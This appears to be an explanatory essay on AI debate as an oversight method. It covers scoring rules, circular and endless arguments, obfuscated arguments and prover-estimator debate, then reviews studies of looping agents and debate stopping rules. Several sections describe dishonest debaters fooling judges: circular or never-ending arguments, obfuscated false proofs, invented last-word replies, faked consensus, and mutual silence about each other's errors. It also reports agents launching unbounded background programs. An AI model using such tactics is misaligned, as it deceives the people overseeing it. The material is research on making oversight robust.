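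This description is enough to work out a verdict. Only even-length strings attack odd-length strings, so no odd-length string attacks another, and every even-length string has an odd-length attacker. The odd-length strings, which all recommend diving right, therefore form an admissible set. By the same reasoning, so do the even-length strings, which recommend diving left. No argument is unattacked, so the grounded extension is empty. The keeper can defend either dive but cannot establish either one. This verdict does not depend on where anyone stops.

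With the representation Baroni and colleagues chose, algorithms can still solve, for infinite frameworks, several problems that are quick to solve for finite ones. They chose it after a more obvious representation, which lists the attacks as pairs of numbered arguments, failed. A finite automaton cannot describe such a list even for an infinite framework in which every argument attacks only itself. More powerful grammars can describe more, but then no program can always determine whether a description specifies a framework at all.

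The method requires a regular pattern that someone knows before the dispute ends. The goalkeeper's reasoning and the traders' offers both have a regular pattern. But B's objections to the patch, which moved from old computers to leap years to translated menus, follow no rule that an automaton could use to generate the next one.

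## How should a debate that never settles be scored?

Even when a dispute follows no regular pattern, as with B's objections to the patch, a designer can stop it after a fixed number of steps and decide how to score each side if the question is still open. Because debaters train on their scores, this decision also affects how they argue in debates that could have finished.

Many proposals for long debates use recursion, which means narrowing the dispute to one sub-claim at a time. Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's debates between people, explained the idea on the podcast AXRP. The arguments for an answer form a tree, with the answer at the top and the grounds for each claim beneath it. One debater has the tree in mind, and the other searches it for a flaw. The judge reads only the path the debate takes. If a capable opponent chose that path and the claim at the end of it is sound, the judge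 has reason to trust the rest of the tree.

A depth limit is the largest number of times a debate may recurse before the judge must decide. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues included one in their 2019 recursion rules. In each round, one debater defended a claim while the other objected to it, and each could raise any number of objections to the other's argument. If a debater challenged an objection and the depth limit allowed another step, the debate continued on only one challenged objection. The rules included no method for choosing that objection, so the team cautiously let the dishonest debater choose.

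### Loops longer than the transcript

In 2020, Barnes, Rohin Shah and Abram Demski discussed in an online forum whether circular arguments could survive in such a game. The discussion began with market making, Evan Hubinger's alternative to debate, in which one model predicts what a person will end up believing and a second model offers arguments to change the person's mind. The second model could argue that 8 − 5 = 2 because 2 + 5 = 8, and later that 2 + 5 = 8 because 8 − 5 = 2. Both equations are wrong, but each follows from the other. If the numbers were much longer, a person might be able to check that one equation follows from the other, but not whether either is correct.

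The same thing can happen when many people divide up a question and none of them sees the whole. Suppose Hana has to find 100 + 100 and may ask a helper, who may ask another. Hana asks Hugo for 2 × 100, and Hugo asks Hedda for 100 + 100. Hedda has nobody left to ask and says 150, so Hugo and Hana both report 150. Hana and Hugo each reworded the question correctly, but neither could see that it had returned to its original form. More helpers would not improve the answer if everyone kept rewording the question in the same way.

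This circle could not arise if every question had to be split into smaller ones, because the questions would eventually be small enough to answer directly. For sums, "smaller" can mean smaller numbers or shorter lists. It is much less clear in what sense "Are the test writers careful?" is smaller than "Is the patch safe?"

Debate has an advantage here because the transcript shows the whole path from the answer down to the latest claim. In the patch dispute, B can point to claims 1 and 4 and say they are the same. But if A's argument takes twelve steps to circle back and the debate stops after five, the transcript contains five different claims and B has no repetition to point to. Those five steps also look just like the start of a long but sound argument that would have ended at step six.

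Shah, Demski and Barnes considered reasons not to worry about long circular arguments. The result might be a stalemate rather than a win for the circular debater, and perhaps short debates can settle most questions people care about. An honest debater could also say early that the debate can't be decided in the time allowed. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge would have to work out which of them was right.

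### Making debaters pay to continue

A more definite proposal from the same discussion is to deduct points from a debater each time it recurses on a statement of its choice. A debater that keeps recursing without making progress will then lose.

Suppose establishing an answer is worth 1 point, each step deducts 0.1, and the depth limit is 5. An honest debater's argument reaches, at depth 3, something the judge can check. A dishonest debater's circular argument is still open at depth 5.

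| Debater's choice | Payments | Prize | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue the honest argument to depth 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Pursue the circular argument to depth 5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Pay for nothing and establish nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One objection was that this would punish the wrong side, because the honest debater would take the penalty for tracing and exposing the circular argument. The reply was that the judge should by default trust only claims that both debaters accept. The honest debater can then offer a different answer, and the dishonest one takes the penalty for supporting its own. As with the grounded extension, the burden of proof falls on whoever makes the claim.

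If neither debater spends anything on arguing, however, the judge sees two conflicting answers and no support for either. This won't happen in the example, because the honest debater can spend 0.3 to win 1. It would happen if the honest argument needed six steps, because the debater would spend 0.5 reaching the limit and win nothing, so it would do better not to start. The stalemate objection therefore holds only for questions whose honest arguments are too long.

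Raising the limit may not help, depending on what a stalemate is worth. Suppose the limit rises to 8 and the debaters split the prize when neither establishes anything. The six-step argument now fits, but a debater who makes it gets only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 from a stalemate. An honest debater will pursue an argument only if the prize, minus the deductions for its steps, is worth more than a stalemate. A designer who wants long arguments therefore has to raise the limit and also make either the deduction per step small or stalemates nearly worthless.

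The payments also leave room for obstruction, because in this version a dishonest debater pays nothing to dispute a true claim, while the honest debater must pay 0.3 to defend it. If the payments went to the opponent, the dishonest debater would gain 0.3 by obstructing. Refunding the winner's payments would remove the problem, and a circular debater would still lose 0.5.

The scheme fails if the judge accepts claim 4 as a plain observation, because A then wins the prize with a circular argument. The formal systems that start from agreed premises fail in the same way.

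### The last word

A debater can prolong a debate without arguing in a circle if the judge tends to believe the last reply. The last speaker then wins, whereas in the quarrels that Gabbay and Woods describe, the winner is the party who tires last. If the debate might stop after any turn, a debater with no honest replies left may have an even chance of getting the last word by inventing one, while conceding would mean certain defeat.

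Demski (2020), in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, tried to remove this incentive by scoring each turn separately. The method relies on defeaters, which are replies that make the judge reject the previous argument if nobody answers them. Demski assumes that every bad proposal and every bad defeater has a defeater.

After each turn, the judge assesses the new statement as if it would go unanswered. A debater who convincingly refutes the previous statement gains 1, and the debater who made that statement loses 2. A concession or an unconvincing reply scores 0. The debate ends at random or when nobody has more to say.

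In Demski's example, someone asks how to spend $100. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the first system is on −2 and the second on +1. The first system replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. This convinces the judge too, and the second system concedes. Both finish on −1, but they would have finished on 0 if the second system had conceded at the start.

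To see when a dishonest reply is worthwhile, suppose that it convinces the judge, and let p be the chance that the opponent then refutes it. The debater keeps its 1 point with probability 1 − p, and otherwise ends up with 1 − 2 = −1. Its average gain is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p.

Since conceding scores 0, replying has the higher expected score when p is below one half. This calculation includes only the reply and the opponent's next move, but Demski saw an advantage in letting debaters learn from such short stretches, because they would have less reason to plan many moves ahead.

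The penalty has to be larger than the gain because the debate may stop before the opponent can answer. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of stopping after each turn, and the opponent refutes every lie it gets a chance to answer, so the probability p that a lie is refuted is 0.9. If the penalty were 1, a lie would gain 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on average, and a losing debater would always do better to lie than to concede. With a penalty of 2, a lie would lose 0.8 on average.

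An honest objection receives the same penalty if a clever opponent convinces the judge that it is wrong. Suppose opponents succeed against 30% of honest objections and 60% of dishonest ones.

| Penalty | Average gain from an honest objection | Average gain from a dishonest objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

A penalty between about 1.7 and 3.3 encourages one kind of objection while discouraging the other. A lower penalty, such as 1, encourages both kinds, and a higher one, such as 5, discourages both. If the chances of refutation were 60% and 80% instead, a penalty of 2 would discourage both kinds, so the right penalty depends on how easily the judge can be fooled.

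Shah pointed out that a lie can go unchallenged when honest objections aren't rewarded. The first debater opens with a lie, and the second concedes because it expects the judge to believe an equally dishonest answer to any objection. In an ordinary zero-sum debate, the second debater would at least have objected, since conceding means losing anyway. The designer may not notice the problem, because debates should also end early when the scoring works and honest debaters concede to opponents who are right. Short debates also give the debaters little practice at answering lies.

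Vojtěch Kovařík, whom Demski quotes, had already warned against scores that are not zero-sum. Suppose pointing out a flaw would raise a debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but will keep quiet if confusion makes both debaters lose. More generally, when debaters can gain or lose together, they may do better by not pointing out each other's mistakes.

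One advantage of Demski's score over a zero-sum contest is that researchers could add a penalty for lying, if they had a tool that could detect lying inside a model. The penalty would fit because both debaters are supposed to be honest under Demski's score. In a zero-sum contest, one side is usually supposed to defend the wrong answer, so penalising every lie would punish that debater for playing its part.

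### When every argument has an answer

Shah's more basic objection applies to any score that depends on the judge. If a clever enough debater can find a defeater for every argument, true or false, the judge reacts to honest and dishonest statements in the same way. For any honest strategy there is then a dishonest one that scores just as well, so no such score can make honesty the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither debater gains by changing theirs alone). Shah expected such debates to end with the second debater conceding to whatever the first one said, or to continue until somebody happened to get the last word.

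Demski accepted this and added a note to the post conceding that it gave little argument for preferring the −2 and +1 score. If a dishonest debater can argue convincingly forever, the judge cannot tell honest from dishonest play, and changing the points won't help.

Debate therefore needs a difference between true and false claims that doesn't come from the scoring. Shah suggested assuming that some honest arguments have no convincing dishonest answer. If every exchange reaches such an argument before the turn limit, the honest debater always has the final convincing reply, and an ordinary zero-sum score is enough. Demski preferred to assume only that dishonest answers are harder to find, though a sufficiently intelligent debater could always find one. On that assumption, honesty may win during training and stop winning once the debaters become more capable, which is a problem because debate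 is meant to supervise increasingly capable systems.

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study a decision-maker who must choose between two courses of action after hearing two better-informed advocates. They assume that the true state of the world limits which arguments each advocate can make. A rule for choosing the winner can therefore use the arguments as evidence about that state, which it cannot do in Shah's worst case.

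### An argument that never repeats or ends

A debate can fail to end if it follows the other side's argument, even when the honest argument would end. Demski illustrated this with two players who disagree about 2 + 2. Suppose the judge can check the result of adding or subtracting 1 but cannot do other sums.

Player 1 says that 2 + 2 = 4. Moving 1 from the first 2 to the second doesn't change the total, and it gives 1 + 3, which equals 4. The judge can check every part of this.

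Player 2 argues that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 is one less than 3. If Player 1 questions 2 + 3 = 6, Player 2 can say that 2 + 4 = 7, then that 2 + 5 = 8, and so on. Each claim follows correctly from the next and none ever repeats, so a detector for circular arguments would not flag the exchange, even though every sum is too large by 1.

Player 2 can also refuse to say which part of Player 1's argument is mistaken. It can claim that Player 1's argument must contain a mistake because its own argument shows that the answer is 5, and then challenge Player 1 to find a mistake in Player 2's argument. If the debate then follows Player 2's argument, it will never reach a sum that the judge can check.

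One remedy is to require each player to dispute a specific claim in the other's argument. Player 2 would then have to choose one of Player 1's claims, which the judge could check at once. The 2019 rules did not quite ensure this, because the dishonest debater could choose to pursue an objection that led back into its own argument. Shah replied that the debate could explore both players' arguments in parallel, with twice the work.

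Player 1 could also ask how long Player 2's argument is. Any number Player 2 gave would eventually prove false in an unlimited debate, but in a limited one Player 2 could name a number too large to test, or avoid the question, as some people did in the 2019 debates.

Payments for recursion handle this argument as they handle a circular one. After five steps, Player 2 has reached 2 + 7 = 10, has paid 0.5 and has still given the judge nothing to check. An endless argument therefore loses to one that ends within the limit, and at best draws with an unsupported claim.

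### Finite arguments that are too large to search

Rewards don't help against a false argument that ends but is too large for anyone to search for the flaw. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with prime numbers.

Suppose A claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. B knows that A is wrong, because a quick calculation called the Miller–Rabin test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But there is no known efficient method for finding the factors of such a number, so neither A nor B knows which of the ten claims is false.

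B has to choose a range to dispute, and A divides it into ten smaller ranges. They repeat this until the judge can check the remaining claim. If B guesses, it has a 1 in 10 chance at each level of choosing the range that contains the factor, so its chance after three levels is 1 in 1,000. A number this large would require far more than three levels.

In the other 999 cases, the judge checks a true claim and A appears to be right. Under the payment rule, A would spend 0.3 on the three steps and collect 1, the same as an honest debater would earn. Barnes's reason for trusting a whole tree after seeing one path doesn't apply here, because it requires an opponent who can find the flaw. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation also arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, so trained debaters may well discover it.

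An earlier method, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by giving up recursion. The debaters must write out the full argument in a form a person could judge. For a software patch, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An honest debater can then win efficiently, but the debaters lose the advantage of concentrating on one small part of the argument.

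### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep recursion but no longer require the critic to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate works as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover receives a small reward that is larger, on average, the more closely the estimator agrees with it.
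2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The rules compare the estimator's earlier probability for the claim with the probability that its new estimates imply. The prover gains if they differ in the direction it predicted and loses if they differ in the other direction.
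5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge assesses the remaining subclaim directly. The prover gains or loses according to whether it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The debate always ends because the number of rounds is fixed, and the estimator wins if neither side can find a flaw. The estimator makes no objections, so it can't prolong the debate by raising new ones.

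In the example of the prime number, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. This is consistent with its view that the number isn't prime, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison in step 4. Suppose the judge can check the claims at the next step. The prover picks one and argues that the estimator's 90% probability that it is true is too low. The prover gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Its average gain from obfuscation is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

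The estimator must give probabilities for combinations of subclaims, rather than for each one separately. If it gave each of the ten claims a 90% chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all ten were true would be about 35%. The prover could point out that this contradicts the estimator's certainty that the number isn't prime.

### Why a dishonest estimator loses

The estimator could also cheat by giving low probabilities to true claims. The rules discourage this by making the rewards larger in each round. The increase depends on ρ (rho), which measures how easily errors about the subclaims can change the conclusion.

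Suppose ρ is 4 and the prover truthfully says the patch is safe. There is one round of subclaims before the judge checks one of them. The rules multiply the reward for initial agreement by 1/16, the reward for exposing an inconsistency by 1/4, and the reward from the judge's check by 1. If a dishonest estimator says the patch is 60% likely to be safe, when an honest one would say 100%, the prover's initial reward falls by 0.4 × 1/16 = 0.025.

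The estimator must now give probabilities for the subclaims. If it gives the true ones, they imply that the patch is certainly safe, which differs from its earlier answer by 0.4, and the prover gains 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1. If it instead gives probabilities consistent with its earlier answer, at least one must be wrong by 0.1 or more, because ρ is 4. The prover picks that subclaim, the judge finds it true, and the prover again gains at least 0.1. Either way, the estimator gives up at least 0.1 to save 0.025.

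This works only if a large error about the conclusion requires a fairly large error about some subclaim. Suppose the patch is safe only if twenty claims are all true. The estimator could claim a 40% chance that exactly one is false and divide that chance equally among the twenty. Each probability would be wrong by only 0.02. The judge's check would penalize the estimator by 0.02, less than the 0.025 it saved, so it would score better by being dishonest.

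Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude this with a condition called ρ-stability. An argument's division into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and at every point the debate might reach.

For example, suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. To overturn the conclusion, someone must discredit at least two of the eight. If they discredit two at random, each has a 1 in 4 chance of being chosen and the conclusion certainly fails, so ρ is 4. With 800 favourable studies out of 1,200, ρ is still 4. In a proof with 1,200 necessary steps, a single error is enough. If the error is equally likely to be in any step, each step has a 1 in 1,200 chance of being wrong and the conclusion certainly fails, so ρ is 1,200.

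### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. The first, completeness, applies to an honest prover who can answer every subclaim correctly and whose argument is ρ-stable. If the debate can recurse d times, this prover can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful the estimator is.

Soundness concerns a prover who may be dishonest. For any prover there is an estimator that limits its average earnings to

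(the share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small error that the estimator can reduce by doing more computation. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable and nobody can answer its subclaims. A lack of stability can therefore make an honest prover lose, but it doesn't help a dishonest one win.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover who answers only 60% of questions correctly earns at most about 0.0023 plus η. The difference is tiny, so detecting it in training takes many debates. The number needed grows roughly as ρ^d, which is 64 here. In ordinary recursive debate with twelve subclaims per step and an opponent who guesses, the corresponding number is 12³ = 1,728.

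The saving is largest when an argument has many subclaims but a small ρ. But the theorem's upper bound on the size of the estimator grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small fixed number, and a real estimator might be much smaller than the bound. Still, the theorem guarantees that the estimator's effort will be comparable to the prover's only when each step has few subclaims, and evidence such as a large body of studies has many.

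The guarantee also concerns averages over many questions. Training on these rewards should favour provers who answer correctly, but any single debate may reward the wrong side. To match the theory, developers would update the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against an opponent that has adapted to its current strategy. The proof in an earlier version contained an error because it defined stability using conditional probabilities for the subclaims. The definition above, from the 2026 version, uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

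For a patch, the method would reward A for providing overlapping tests, so that the case for safety would still hold if any one of them were in doubt. It would be much less useful if A's only argument were a long proof in which every step was necessary. A could lose even if the proof were correct and A could defend every step, because the argument would be unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might write such proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on less exact evidence.

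## How often do conversing AI systems loop, and what detects it?

Payments for recursion and similar scoring rules are useful only if AI systems do argue in circles or stall. Most counts of loops come from settings other than debate before a judge. Some cover agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, and others cover multi-agent debates that aim at a joint answer. The counts also mix two kinds of loop, either of which can occur without the other. In a program loop, code or a standing instruction triggers another step regardless of what the last step contained. In a loop of argument, the content returns to where it started or nobody's position changes.

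### Program loops

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops with no effective limit. Their tool reported 74, and they confirmed 68 of these by hand. The confirmed loops were in 47 projects, about 0.7% of those searched, though the true share may be higher because the tool may have missed some loops.

In one confirmed case, a program calls a model, which may ask for a web search. The program adds the request to the conversation and calls the model again, as long as the model keeps asking for searches. The conversation grows each time, so each call costs more than the last. Popular toolkits for building agents offer turn limits that would prevent this, but developers may leave them out or apply them to the wrong part of the program. Hou and colleagues excluded conversations whose only problem is that their content makes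 no progress, because these can't be detected from source code, so their figure doesn't measure how often agents argue in circles.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to start loops on purpose after a false alarm. Two agents had seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner shut one of them down. It later emerged that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

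The researchers then made four attempts with agents called Ash and Flux, which ran on the model Kimi K2.5. They asked Ash to check its files until nothing changed, and it stopped after waiting about three minutes. When asked to update and monitor a file, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the two agents compared notes, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but recovered after about six minutes. Finally, a researcher told each agent to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

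The last attempt produced a program loop because the instructions required a reply to every message. The agents weren't arguing in circles, since they went on to design a protocol for coordinating their work.

### Repetition and drift in conversations

MAST, a 2025 classification of failures in multi-agent systems, is more relevant to the question. According to Shapira and colleagues, the UC Berkeley researchers who developed it found circular exchanges across seven software frameworks. One of its categories is step repetition, which *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes as needlessly redoing finished steps without new context. Another is failing to notice that the conditions for stopping have been met.

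*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists step repetition as 15.7% of failures and missed stopping conditions as 12.4%. These percentages match the Berkeley team's, so the two sources provide only one measurement. Because the percentages are shares of failures, they don't show what share of conversations loop.

In the same paper's tests of its own investigation agents with Gemini-3-Flash, step repetition appeared in 71% of the successful runs and 59% of the failed ones. An investigator may have good reason to check something twice, and a detector that treated all repetition as failure would flag a larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones.

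Long discussions can also drift away from their question. The nearest MAST category is task derailment, at 7.4% of failures. *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* (2026) describes a 200-round conversation between two AI systems in which keyword repetition was low for the first 50 rounds, rose over the next 50 and increased further after that. This is a single conversation, and the paper doesn't suggest that all such conversations deteriorate.

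The best available estimate for arguments comes from *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a system in which two different models first answer a question separately. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the models agreed at once on 80.12% of questions. Debate settled another 14.31%. On the remaining 5.57%, the models kept swapping answers, stuck to opposite answers or ran out of rounds. So about 28% of the debates that began were still unresolved when the system stopped them. These counts don't cover circular arguments between debaters before a judge.

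### Turn limits and repeated words

The simplest stopping rule is a limit on the number of turns, regardless of their content. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) reports that almost all multi-agent debate systems have such a limit. A higher limit doesn't necessarily help. On GPQA, a set of 198 difficult graduate-level science questions, the debate system HCP-MAD had an accuracy of 55.05% with a limit of two rounds, 54.04% with four and 50.00% with six. The fall from two rounds to six amounts to ten questions. On MMLU, accuracy barely changed.

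Another rule in Tillmann's review removes an agent from the discussion once it has given the same answer twice. This saves effort when several models are looking for a joint answer. In the patch dispute, the rule would silence A as soon as A had said twice that the patch was safe, however good A's reasons were.

A program can also look for repeated text. A's four claims are all worded differently, so a test for exact repetition would find nothing until A returned to claim 1. A looser test divides the number of distinct words that two sentences share by the total number of distinct words in the two sentences. The table compares claim 1, "The patch is safe", with three other statements.

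| Statement | Relation to claim 1 | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The patch passes its tests | a separate ground | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| The authors write safe patches like this one | includes claim 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| The authors wrote forty safe patches before this one | independent evidence | 2/11 = 0.18 |

The legitimate ground scores highest. If the program counts "patch" and "patches" as the same word, the last two scores rise to 0.33 and 0.30. The circular claim then scores highest, but no sensible threshold would separate it from the independent evidence.

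### Similar meaning in different words

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A program that compares embeddings can recognise a restatement that shares few words with the original. It may still have trouble telling the circular claim from the independent evidence in the table above, because both are about the authors' safe patches.

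The most detailed study of repeated meaning is of single models working through a problem, not of conversations. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen because models tend to get stuck on them. There are 100 each of seven kinds: square roots, long division, Newton's method, the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, route planning and logical paradoxes. They counted numerical loops, in which a model repeats digits, separately from statement loops, in which it repeats sentences.

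| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.14% | 44.86% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.43% | 4.29% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.76% | 0.57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 5.00% | 0.29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 4.43% | 0.29% |

Statement loops were common mainly in openly available models trained to reason at length before answering. The LoopBench problems were also unusually likely to cause loops. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them but on only 7.5% of SuperGPQA, a more ordinary set of graduate-level questions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

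A statement loop typically begins when a model can't solve a problem, writes "But" or "Wait", and tries again. Duan and colleagues recorded the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, which can serve as embeddings. They averaged these over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the content became circular well before any text repeated, with newly worded sentences cycling through the same few clusters. Once the text itself began to repeat, the model gave more and more weight to its recent repetitions, which made further repetition more likely.

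This delay makes an early warning possible. The researchers trained a simple classifier to give each sentence a score x, which is positive if the hidden state resembles those found in loops. Single scores are noisy, so a cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) adds them up:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r),

where r is the average score in transcripts without a loop. The total grows only while scores stay above r, and it can't fall below zero. The alarm sounds when the total has been above a threshold h for p sentences in a row. The researchers set h for each model in proportion to the highest total they had seen in transcripts without loops.

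Suppose r is 1, h is 2 and p is 3, and six sentences score 0.5, 2, 0.4, 3, 3 and 3. The totals are 0, 1, 0.4, 2.4, 4.4 and 6.4. The isolated high score in the second sentence has no lasting effect, and the alarm sounds at the sixth.

Across eight models, the test gave early warning of 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences before the text began to repeat. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of transcripts without a loop. Flagging a loop at the first sentence above the threshold caught more loops (72% to 86%) but raised the false alarm rate to 40% to 62%.

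The researchers tested on equal numbers of looping and normal transcripts, but loops are usually much rarer. The model with the lowest of the eight false alarm rates, 24%, detected 74% of loops. If 100 of 1,000 transcripts contained a loop, it would catch 74 of them and raise 216 false alarms at those rates. About three in four alarms would be wrong, which may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts a closer look.

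Applying this to debate would also require the debaters' hidden states, which outsiders can't obtain for most commercial models. A model that keeps retrying a failed solution, which Duan and colleagues call circular reasoning, is closer to bare repetition than to begging the question. A's circular argument in the patch dispute is only four short sentences long, so a cumulative test would have little evidence to add up.

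### Swapped and frozen answers

Other detectors track only the answers, not the text. HCP-MAD has two counters, one for each way its pair of models can get stuck.

The exchange counter covers models that keep adopting each other's answers. If the first says "safe" and the second "unsafe", they may persuade each other and swap, then swap back. Let e be 1 if each model's answer is the one the other gave in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The counter is

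Eₜ = (Eₜ₋₁ + 1) × eₜ,

so it goes up by one with each swap and returns to zero when the pattern breaks. The deadlock counter D works the same way, except that it goes up when both models repeat their own answers from the previous round while still disagreeing. When either counter reaches 2, the debate ends and a larger group of models votes.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect by switching this stopping rule off. Their debating models were Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B.

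| Test | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with it | Tokens per question without it | Tokens with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.02% | 86.30% | 2,753 | 1,977 |
| GPQA | 51.52% | 54.04% | 4,180 | 3,724 |

The rule reduced cost by 28% on MMLU and 11% on GPQA, with no sign of harm to accuracy. On GPQA, only five more questions were answered correctly, too few to show that stopping early improves the answers. The votes held after stuck debates were right on 62.20% of the MMLU questions they decided, so a stuck debate was a good sign that a question was hard.

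### Testing whether the agents have converged

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses a judge model, which scores how closely the agents' positions agree, from 0 to 1. The system then decides whether it has enough evidence to stop. It needs two probability distributions, estimated from earlier debates: f₁ for the scores that occur when the agents have usefully converged, and f₀ for those that occur when they haven't. After each round with score s, it adds

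log [f₁(s) / f₀(s)]

to a running total. With α and β as the two error rates that the designer will tolerate, the debate stops with a finding of consensus when the total reaches log((1 − β)/α). It stops with a finding of no consensus when the total falls to log(β/(1 − α)). If both error rates are 5%, these limits are 2.94 and −2.94.

In Morandi's worked example, scores average 0.67 under f₁ and 0.37 under f₀. A score of 0.85 adds 4.71, which ends the debate after one round with consensus. A score of 0.20 subtracts 3.93, which ends it after one round without consensus. A score of 0.30 subtracts about 2.52, so the debate would need a second round with a similar score to stop.

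Morandi tried this with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 200 MMLU questions and 200 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured usage as the number of model calls per question.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K calls | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds of debate | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
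| Sequential test, at most eight rounds | 97.0% | 4.06 | 94.2% | 31.96 |

On GSM8K, the sequential test needed about a quarter as many calls as five rounds of debate. But debate did not improve accuracy, and a simple vote needed even fewer calls. None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant.

On MMLU, the test ran to its limit of eight rounds on 99.5% of questions because the judge's scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The scores averaged 0.93 when the agents' final answer was right and 0.95 when it was wrong. Morandi considers this a useful warning, since a designer can compare the two distributions before relying on the test. But the comparison needs more data than the 40 questions used for each task. At the accuracies in the table, 40 questions would include two or three wrong answers on MMLU and probably none or one on GSM8K, so f₀ is based on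 very few examples.

A simpler rule stops the debate when the score has changed by 0.05 or less since the last round. In Morandi's simulation, this rule was right 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. The simulation drew every score independently, so a stable score could not have been informative, and real debates might differ. Morandi did not test agents that try to mislead the judge, and notes that an agent could make a debate stop quickly on a wrong answer by creating the appearance of consensus.

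### Measuring the spread of answers

Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, stop a debate when the agents' answers are concentrated enough. If pᵢ is the share of agents who give answer i, the stance entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

It is 0 when everyone agrees and highest when the answers are evenly spread. With n agents, the debate stops when H is below

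θ = H_max × (1 − e^(−0.14n)),

where H_max is the highest possible entropy for that number of answer options. The researchers chose the constant 0.14 because it gave the best average accuracy on 100 separate MMLU questions.

With four options, H_max is 2. The threshold for three agents is 0.69. A two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.92, which is above that threshold, so all three must agree before they can stop. The threshold for seven agents is 1.25, so they can stop at a four-three split (0.99) but not at a three-two-two split (1.56).

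The threshold grows with the number of options, and with many options it becomes too lenient. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, which gives seven agents a threshold of 2.08. If the agents split two, two, two and one across four answers, the entropy is 1.95 and the debate stops, even though three answers are tied for the most votes.

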